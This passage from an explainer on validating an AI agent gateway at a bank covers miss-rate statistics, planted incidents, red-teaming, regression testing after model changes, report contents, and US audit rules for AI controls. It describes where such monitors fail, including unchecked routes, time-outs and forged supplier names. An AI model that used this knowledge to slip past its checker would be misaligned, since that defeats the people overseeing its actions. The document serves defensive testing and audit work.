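Suppose the bank has 40 working days for its first round of tests. It could use six to set up canaries and compare the payment log with the gateway's, and four to break the checker in a copy of the system. These tests take little time, and a failure in either can make a good detection rate irrelevant.

Planted incidents take longer. Each one takes 20 minutes to write and check, so 300 take 100 hours, or about 13 days. Halving the width of the resulting interval would take 1,200 incidents and 50 days. After the first few hundred, the bank will probably learn more from people looking for attacks its fraud team did not think of, so it could spend 14 days on red-teaming and the last three on reviewer drills.

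Fifty drills is a small sample. Running another 100 would narrow the margin of error on the overall estimate from ±3.9 percentage points to ±3.3, while planting another 100 incidents would narrow it to ±3.6.

A company with only five days can still set up basic canaries, test what happens when the checker stops, and plant 59 incidents. If the gateway catches all 59, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate on incidents of that kind is below 5%.

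### What to repeat after a change

A result describes the gateway as it was when tested, so after each change the bank has to decide which results are out of date.

| Change | Repeat before release | Repeat soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's model | All planted incidents, recorded harmless payments, and past attacks five times each | Red-teaming within a month |
| Agent's model | Tests in which the agent chooses its own actions, including planted instructions | Review of blocked actions for new kinds of mistake |
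| Tool or route | Canaries on that route, planted incidents that use it, and a test of what happens when it fails | Daily log comparison for the first week |
| Policy or rule | Replay of recorded sessions, plus allowed and forbidden cases for the rule | Review of all new blocks for the first week |
| No known change | Canaries every hour, outage tests on a copy every month, planted incidents every quarter, red-teaming every year | Regular reviewer drills |

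The last row is necessary because agents' tasks and attackers' methods change even when the gateway does not. Some of each quarter's planted incidents should be new.

After a change to the checker's model, the bank should run the same 300 incidents through both versions and read every case on which they disagree. Suppose the new version misses nine payments that the old one caught and catches three that the old one missed, so detection falls from 90% to 88%. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would still occur about 7% of the time, so the bank can't tell from the counts alone whether the new version is worse. But if all nine new misses involve forged supplier names, the bank has found a specific weakness to fix.

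### What a validation report should state

Someone who reads only "the gateway catches 90% of attacks" cannot tell whether the figure applies to them. A validation report should state:

- what traffic the test used, and what the agents were doing in it;
- how many dangerous and harmless actions it included, and how many independent scenarios they came from;
- the result for each of the four questions, with its interval, and the false block rate at the same setting;
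- the date and the versions of the agent's model, the checker's model, the rules and the tools;
- who wrote the attacks, what they knew about the gateway, and whether its developers had seen the attacks;
- who decided which actions were dangerous, and how often a second judge agreed.

Published evaluations of auto mode meet these requirements unevenly. Anthropic names the exact versions of Claude Code and Codex that Trajectory Labs tested, and notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review a week before publication, which could change the results. But it does not give the number of attacks behind Apollo's 7%. Ji and colleagues give an interval that accounts for similarity between actions from the same prompt, and they report how often a human judge agreed with the model that labelled the actions.

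The bank could write: "Version 4.2 of the gateway flagged 270 of 300 dangerous payments (90%, 95% interval 86% to 93%). Our fraud team wrote the payments, which the vendor had not seen, and planted them in sessions recorded in October. We estimate that the gateway stops 81% of such payments after allowing for unchecked routes, time-outs and staff approvals."

### Audit duties and official guidance

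Large AI developers will soon have to show outside auditors evidence that their controls work. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on the safety of their most advanced models. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight: the controls themselves, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls are meant partly to keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, which is part of what an agent gateway does.

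*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have until December 31, 2026, to hire an auditor and until January 31, 2027, to put in place minimum internal standards for their technical controls. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

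The terms that Webindia123 reports do not name a test method or a threshold. The auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", so each company can set its own standard. A gateway that stops 81% of dangerous actions could pass if its developer had promised 80%, but one that stops 30% could also pass if its developer had promised only to run a check. The minimum standards due in January could be more specific.

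Some auditors also want rules for their own profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both pieces come from people in the audit business who could gain from stricter rules, but the concern is reasonable, because an auditor who only confirms that a gateway is switched on can charge much less than one who plants 300 incidents in its traffic.

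Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires annual outside audits from January 1, 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The audit covers compliance with the developer's own published framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A deleted code branch or a fraudulent invoice does far less harm than that, so an auditor would probably examine a gateway only if the framework relied on it to prevent something much worse.

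The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and Morrison Foerster notes that the report must describe its methodology. Neither account mentions a required test or a maximum miss rate. The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls", which the law does not define, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes.

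A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. An auditor can check a promise to plant 300 incidents every quarter and publish the miss rate, but would struggle to check a promise of "appropriate safeguards". The developer may also redact the report to protect trade secrets or security, so outsiders may not see the details. According to DLA Piper, the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full version.

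NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed the audit requirement, arguing that the necessary auditing infrastructure does not exist. NetChoice has an interest in lighter regulation, but US government researchers also describe the methods as immature. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with government and outside experts. They found that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use were still "nascent".

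Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, including whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides consistent service and whether it is secure against attack. These overlap with detection and availability, but the report covers AI systems in general and does not prescribe tests for agent gateways. Its open questions include how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks. NIST's older catalogue of security controls is more concrete and includes regular tests with harmless code, but only for malware protection.

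None of this directly binds the example bank, which uses an AI model but does not train one. A European bank would have to meet DORA's requirements for attack tests, which do prescribe a method. The bank still has to decide for itself how many dangerous payments the gateway must stop.

Anthropic judges its 17% miss rate by comparison with the alternatives. It calls the gate a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. A bank can also work backwards from the losses it will accept:

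required share stopped = 1 − accepted loss / (number of dangerous payments × average loss)

Suppose the bank expects 50 dangerous payments a year, averaging $4,000 each, and will accept a loss of $20,000. The gateway must then stop 90% of them. Its detection rate is 0.90, but its combined rate is only 0.81, so the bank would lose about $38,500. Sending the overnight file through the gateway and making the gateway fail closed would reduce the loss to about $34,400. To reach $20,000 without better detection, the gateway would also have to block every flagged payment outright, including the harmless ones that staff now release.

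The number of dangerous payments is the least certain input. The bank might estimate 50 from its fraud records, but most of those records predate the agent. If the true number is 100, the gateway has to stop 95% of them.
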